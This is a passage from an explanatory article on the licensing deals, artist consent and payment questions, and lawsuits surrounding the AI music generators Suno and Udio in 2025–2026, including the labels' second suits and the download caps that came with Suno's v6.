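Udio's users lost much more. They had 48 hours to retrieve the songs they had made, and many had been paying for the service. On Reddit they wrote that they felt betrayed, and many vowed to cancel their subscriptions. One accused Universal of taking away "our democratic download freedoms". Complete Music Update reported much debate about whether anyone would want the licensed version of Udio. A service with few subscribers is unlikely to pay musicians much.

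Newton-Rex wrote on X that he felt "pretty sorry" for these users, but he put all the blame on Udio. He argued that this would not have happened if Udio had licensed its data from the start. He is right that Udio took the legal risk without its customers' knowledge. But Universal objects to the downloads themselves, so if it had licensed Udio from the beginning, Udio might never have offered them.

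## Do the deals give individual artists consent and pay?

The deals give artists more say over their voices than over training. Warner's artists can decide whether Suno may use their names and voices, but Warner has not announced a similar choice about training on their recordings. Warner says its artists and songwriters will share in Suno's subscription revenue, though neither company has disclosed how much they will get. Independent musicians can join the deals through the distributors Believe and TuneCore. Those who don't would probably have to sue Suno to be paid for its past use of their work.

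### Three kinds of permission

A company that sells licensed AI music may need three kinds of permission:

- **Training on a recording:** the owner of the recording, usually a label, can allow this.
- **Using an artist's name, voice or likeness:** the artist decides, for example, whether fans may generate new songs in their voice.
- **Using a composition:** this is up to the songwriter or the songwriter's publisher.

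If a singer signed to Warner records someone else's song, Warner can license the recording for training even if she refuses to let her voice be used in AI-generated songs. Neither she nor Warner can consent on the songwriter's behalf.

In an announcement quoted in Drew Thurlow's *Why This Messy Suno/ WMG Deal Is Still a Big Win*, Warner and Suno promised artists and songwriters "full control" over the use of their names, images, likenesses, voices and compositions in new AI-generated music. They did not list recordings or mention training, so Suno may be able to train on an artist's albums without asking the artist. Fairly Trained's standard would also allow this.

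Suno's later deals seem to depend more on artists' consent. BMG's deal covers artists and songwriters who choose to take part, according to Music Business Worldwide. Suno is also adding music from participating Believe and TuneCore artists to v6, the models it launched on 9 September 2026, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*.

| Suno's partner | What artists or songwriters personally choose |
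|---|---|
| Warner | Whether new AI songs may use their name, image, likeness, voice or compositions |
| BMG | Whether to take part in a deal that covers recordings and compositions |
| Believe and TuneCore | Whether to take part, which includes adding their music to the models |

WBUR (2026) reported that Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, plans a service where fans can play with and alter the music of willing artists. Those artists would be consenting to remixing, but it's unclear from this plan whether Universal or Warner asks artists before Udio trains on their recordings.

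Some artists may also not be free to refuse. Thurlow wondered whether Warner would pressure its artists to opt in, and whether those who had not yet earned back their advances would have any choice. He still expected many more artists to hold out than had refused streaming.

Few artists have had to decide so far whether to consent. Suno still blocks prompts that ask for a song in the likeness of a known artist, and its chief product officer, Jack Brody, calls the products built around individual artists "phase two". One singer-songwriter, Ali Gatie, already lets fans remix his songs on Suno, but he said he might be paid for it later.

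Songwriters have a further problem, because a label often doesn't control the composition. Gadi Oron, who runs CISAC, the international confederation of songwriters' collecting societies, warned that "labels can only license the rights they control", dancingteeth reported. Warner also owns a large music publisher, so it can license many compositions. But a hit often has several writers with different publishers, so Warner may control only part of the composition.

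### Who gets paid

Brody told Axios that Suno's agreements share revenue with rights holders, but he would not disclose the terms. Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, told staff that Warner's artists and songwriters would share in what Suno earns from its more than 2 million paying subscribers, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters*.

Constantin was gloomier about the launch, saying that the labels get paid from the first day while artists wait for products that don't exist yet. Both accounts could be right. Suno pays Warner, and Warner decides what to pass on, so an artist's share depends on Warner's policy and the artist's contract. ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026) likewise reports that the labels will decide how to distribute the money. Under a typical record contract, a label keeps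 an artist's royalties until they cover the advance. An artist whose royalties are still $50,000 short of the advance might therefore be credited with a share of Suno's revenue without receiving any cash.

Thurlow guessed that artists who opted in would be paid in proportion to their share of streams. Suno's annual revenue was running at $300 million in February 2026. If, for illustration, it paid out a fifth of that, or $60 million, an artist with one in every 100,000 streams would get $600 a year. Monica Corton, a critic whom dancingteeth cites, feared that paying by share of streams would favour stars over the independent artists whose music was also used to train the model.

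The alternative is attribution, which means paying each artist according to how much their music contributed to a given output. Thurlow had seen no evidence that anyone could trace a recording's influence through training to a finished song. Dancingteeth disagreed and pointed to Musical AI, a start-up that has built attribution on top of fully licensed models. Attribution is much easier with those models than with ones like Suno's old models, whose developer did not license the music or pay by the song.

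The American Federation of Musicians, a union that represents session musicians, sued Universal and Warner on 5 June 2026, two years after backing the labels' own suits. It claims that they licensed its members' recordings to Udio, and in Warner's case also to Suno, "without compensation or credit". The union argues that an article in its agreement with the labels requires them to pay musicians when they put a recording to a new use. In August, Universal asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the agreement sets no rate for this use. The dispute shows that a label can sell a training licence before it has settled what it owes the people who played on the record.

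### The $2,000 data bill and the $12.50 share

Before the licences, Suno had paid almost nothing for music. In November 2025 *Billboard* reported on a pitch deck that the company had apparently shown investors. According to *Blunt Magazine*, Suno had spent over $32 million on computing and $2,000 on data since January 2024, figures that Newton-Rex publicised. Suno has admitted to training on tens of millions of recordings, so $2,000 comes to a tiny fraction of a cent per recording.

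According to Gizmodo, *Billboard* also noted that the deck included no plan to license music for training. Suno announced its deal with Warner the same month. The deck is good evidence that Suno treated music as free until then, but it doesn't show what the company pays now.

Mat Dryhurst, an artist who also develops AI tools, argued that an equal split of the $250 million Suno had just raised would give $12.50 each. That implies 20 million shares, which would be plausible if each recording in the training data counted as one share. On that basis, a musician with 100 recordings would get $1,250.

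The $250 million is a single investment, whereas a licence would normally draw on revenue every year. But even if Suno handed over its entire $300 million of annual revenue, each of the 20 million shares would be only $15 a year. Dryhurst's calculation is therefore a fair warning to any musician who expects to live on training fees.

It is a weaker argument against requiring licences. Nobody has to split the money equally, and the owner of a famous catalogue would not accept $12.50 a song. Newton-Rex also wants companies to ask first, which has value even if the fee is negligible, because a musician who thinks $12.50 is too little can refuse.

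### Did the labels fold?

Dryhurst also objected that the deals didn't pay for pretraining, the main stage of training, when a model learns from the whole dataset. If he is right, artists would earn money when fans remix their songs but not when a model learns from them. That matters because most users of a song generator never ask for a particular artist, and Suno doesn't let them. The published terms don't show whether he is right. BMG's deal pays for Suno's past use of its music, but according to *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell* (Schwarzkopp, 2026), outsiders still don't know what is in Warner's.

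The technology journalist Casey Newton thought the labels had given in. Warner had accused Suno of infringement on a huge scale, then settled without a ruling on fair use, let Suno keep its downloads and became its partner. The start-ups that had licensed their music from the beginning felt this most strongly. According to dancingteeth, one founder asked why it mattered to be ethical "if we just get left behind". Dancingteeth's former company, Mubert, had once approached the major labels with licensed technology, and they told Mubert that it was "legal hell" and to leave them alone.

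Thurlow, who used to work for Sony and Warner, called the Warner deal a win for musicians because Suno would have to move from scraped music to licensed models, artists could opt in and get paid, and the industry now had a way to make money from fans who were already remixing songs for free. He admitted that this was a "rosy picture", and he discloses that he knows many people at Suno and has spent time at its offices.

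Events since then support parts of his case. BMG and Believe followed Warner, and Suno withdrew its old models, which is much of what the labels could have hoped to win with an injunction, so "folded" is too strong a word for what Warner did. His second reason has less support, because ten months after the deal Suno was still developing the products that artists were supposed to opt in to. Shulman (2026), *Introducing v6*, lists them under "What comes next".

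### What Suno delivered with v6

Brody said Suno trained v6 from scratch on different data from earlier models and used nothing from Universal or Sony. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026), the company combined its partners' licensed music with user data. Suno said this data consisted of users' preferences, not audio they had uploaded. Suno generates two versions of every song and learns from which one the user prefers.

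Suno also capped downloads, though less strictly than Warner's announcement had suggested. Free users were supposed to get none, but Suno allows them up to seven trial downloads in total, without commercial rights. Pro subscribers get 20 a month and Premier subscribers get 60. Since 3 September, paying users have had to use a download on a song before they can release or sell it.

A Premier subscriber can generate about 2,000 songs a month, so the cap allows downloads of 3% of those before any extra purchases. A large exception is that Premier subscribers can export separate instrument and vocal tracks without limit from Suno Studio, the company's editing program. This suits professionals who want to finish a song elsewhere, but someone could also recombine the tracks into the original song.

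### The September 2026 suit

On 18 September, nine days after the launch, Universal and Sony sued Suno again, this time over 60,202 of the recordings they say they found in its training data. Judge Saylor had suggested a separate case when he refused to let them expand the first one, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026).

The labels call v6 "the fruit of the same poisoned tree". They allege that Suno built it by knowledge distillation, which means training a new model to reproduce what an older one has learned. Suppose the old model learned from Universal's records how a convincing soul vocal sounds. If Suno trained v6 on songs the old model generated, v6 could learn the same skill without processing a Universal recording.

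Suno's statements are consistent with this. According to Schwarzkopp, Shulman said on a *Billboard* podcast that v6 drew on the outputs of earlier versions as well as on user data. Even training on preference data may involve generated audio, because a model normally has to process both songs to learn why users prefer one to the other, and Suno's old models generated those songs. Suno told Music Business Worldwide that it had not used uploaded audio, which does not rule out using generated audio.

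Suno rejected the suit as flawed in fact and law. Translations of its reply to the press differ on what it used to train v6. In *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (Begeek, 2026), Suno says it trained the model on its partners' licensed content, its own team's work and its users' "creations" and preferences. *唱片巨頭再告 Suno AI 侵權 批其新模型為「毒樹之果」* (葉, 2026) refers to users' interactions instead. The difference matters because users' creations on Suno are largely songs that the old models generated.

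Even if Suno trained v6 on songs from its old model, as the labels claim, the labels may struggle to show that v6 infringes. Those songs might count only as soundalikes, and then it is hard to see why training on them would infringe the labels' recordings. The claim over the old models doesn't have this problem, because Suno copied the recordings themselves years ago, and retiring the models doesn't undo that.

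The labels also cite Suno's deals with Warner, BMG and Believe as proof that a market for training licences exists, which they hope will count against fair use. But both California judges in the 2025 book cases refused to treat lost training fees as market harm.

In its answer of 20 October, Suno again relied on fair use. It also accused the labels of copyright misuse, alleging that they were trying to extend a monopoly over music, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026). Newton-Rex does not seem to have commented publicly on v6, artists' shares or this suit.

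### Sony's case against Udio, and the service Udio promised

Sony has done much the same with Udio. After a judge refused to let Sony expand its original case, it filed a second one on 20 July 2026 over 30,117 recordings that it says it found in Udio's training data (Ross, 2026, *Sony Music sues Udio again, claiming infringement of 30,000 tracks*). Sony is seeking about $4.5 billion, or $150,000 for each recording.

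Udio has been slower than Suno to replace its product. It promised to launch its licensed service in 2026, but in September Kyncl still listed Udio among the partners that had yet to launch theirs. Until the service opens, Universal's artists can't earn anything from fans' remixes on it, so any money they get from Udio has to come from the settlement or from other licence fees. Universal has not published its artists' share of either.

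### Musicians outside the deals

Suno trained its old models on nearly all the music it could find online, which probably included recordings by independent musicians with no connection to Warner, BMG or Believe. If Suno's account of v6 is accurate, it has stopped using those musicians' recordings, but it hasn't offered to pay them for the years when it did. BMG got such a payment for its artists without suing.

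Some independent musicians can take part through TuneCore, which lets them release songs without a label. Merlin, which negotiates licences for independent labels, had not signed with Suno by June 2026, according to AI Musicpreneur. Thurlow, though optimistic, thought the Warner deal put independents at a disadvantage.

Others have gone to court. The country singer Anthony Justice sued Suno in June 2025, and his case depends partly on whether Suno's outputs infringe existing recordings, Neon Music reported. Suno replied that its outputs can't infringe a recording, whatever the model was trained on, because they are entirely new sounds. Jack Righteous' *Suno, Poseidon Wave Media & AI Music Licensing* reports that the company behind The American Dollar, an instrumental duo, sued in May 2026 over training on the duo's catalogue.

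In September the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other artists proposed a class action against Suno over the use of artists' names and likenesses, which a label's training licence wouldn't cover. They allege that Suno exploited their identities commercially without consent. Suno says the claims have no merit.

Independents also have less leverage than the major labels. A US copyright owner can generally claim statutory damages, the source of the $150,000 per work, only if they registered the work before the infringement began or within three months of publishing it. A musician who didn't register in time would have to prove their actual losses or the profits Suno made from their song, which is very hard for one recording among tens of millions.
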